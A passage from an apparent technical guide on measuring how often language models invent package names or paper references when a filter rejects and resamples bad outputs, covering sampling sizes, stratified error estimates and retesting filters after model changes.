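The raw rate should come only from first draws, because later draws overrepresent the prompts that keep failing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts fail on the first draw. Thirty of these pass on the next draw, and the other 20 fail ten more times each. The system has then rejected 250 of 1,230 draws, or about 20%, although only 5% of the first draws failed. The 5% is the better figure for comparing models, but the retry count is more useful for estimating how much computing the system needs.

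Developers can then group the rejected references by likely cause, as PALLA does with compiler errors. For package names, useful groups might include import names mistaken for package names, names close to a real package's name, names the user supplied, and mistakes by the checker. Next, developers can look for the same causes among the accepted outputs. If many rejected names are import names, for example, they should search the accepted outputs for `pil` and other import names that somebody has registered as packages.

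Rechecking rejected names from time to time is also useful. A new legitimate project or an attacker may have registered a name that was absent last month. Either way, the raw rate will fall even if the model has not changed, so a lower rate is not always an improvement.

To estimate how many accepted references are wrong, a reviewer must take a random sample of accepted outputs and check whether each reference suits its purpose. A log of rejections cannot provide this estimate.

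The sample has to be fairly large. A standard statistical test would detect the difference between 15.8% and 25% only about 63% of the time with 200 references from each of the two generators, and about 90% of the time with 400. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 references, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

If 5% of accepted outputs needed a retry, a random sample of 400 will include only about 20 of them. The developer can review another 200 of these and then weight each group's results by its share of accepted outputs. If 15% of references accepted on the first draw are wrong and 40% of those accepted later are, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 16%. Reporting only the overall rate would hide the much higher error rate among references accepted after a retry.

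Developers should repeat the measurements with the filter off whenever the model changes, because newer models do not always hallucinate less. In Naser's audit, the hallucination rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer Haiku was also worse under the looser threshold, at 22.8% compared with 19.2%. With a perfect existence check, users would have seen no invented papers from either version.

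The test should run the old and new models with the same prompts and sampling settings, and check both sets of outputs against the same copy of the registry. Turning the filter off means recording the first output regardless of the filter's verdict, without showing it to users or letting an agent install anything. The prompts should include some recent ones from real users, since a fixed set gradually becomes less representative and may end up in the training data of later models.

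Learned filters need retesting whenever the model changes. The rule against leading whitespace worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B but would have discarded good programs from Gemma. A team that switched models without rechecking the rule could mistake the filter's errors for the new model's.
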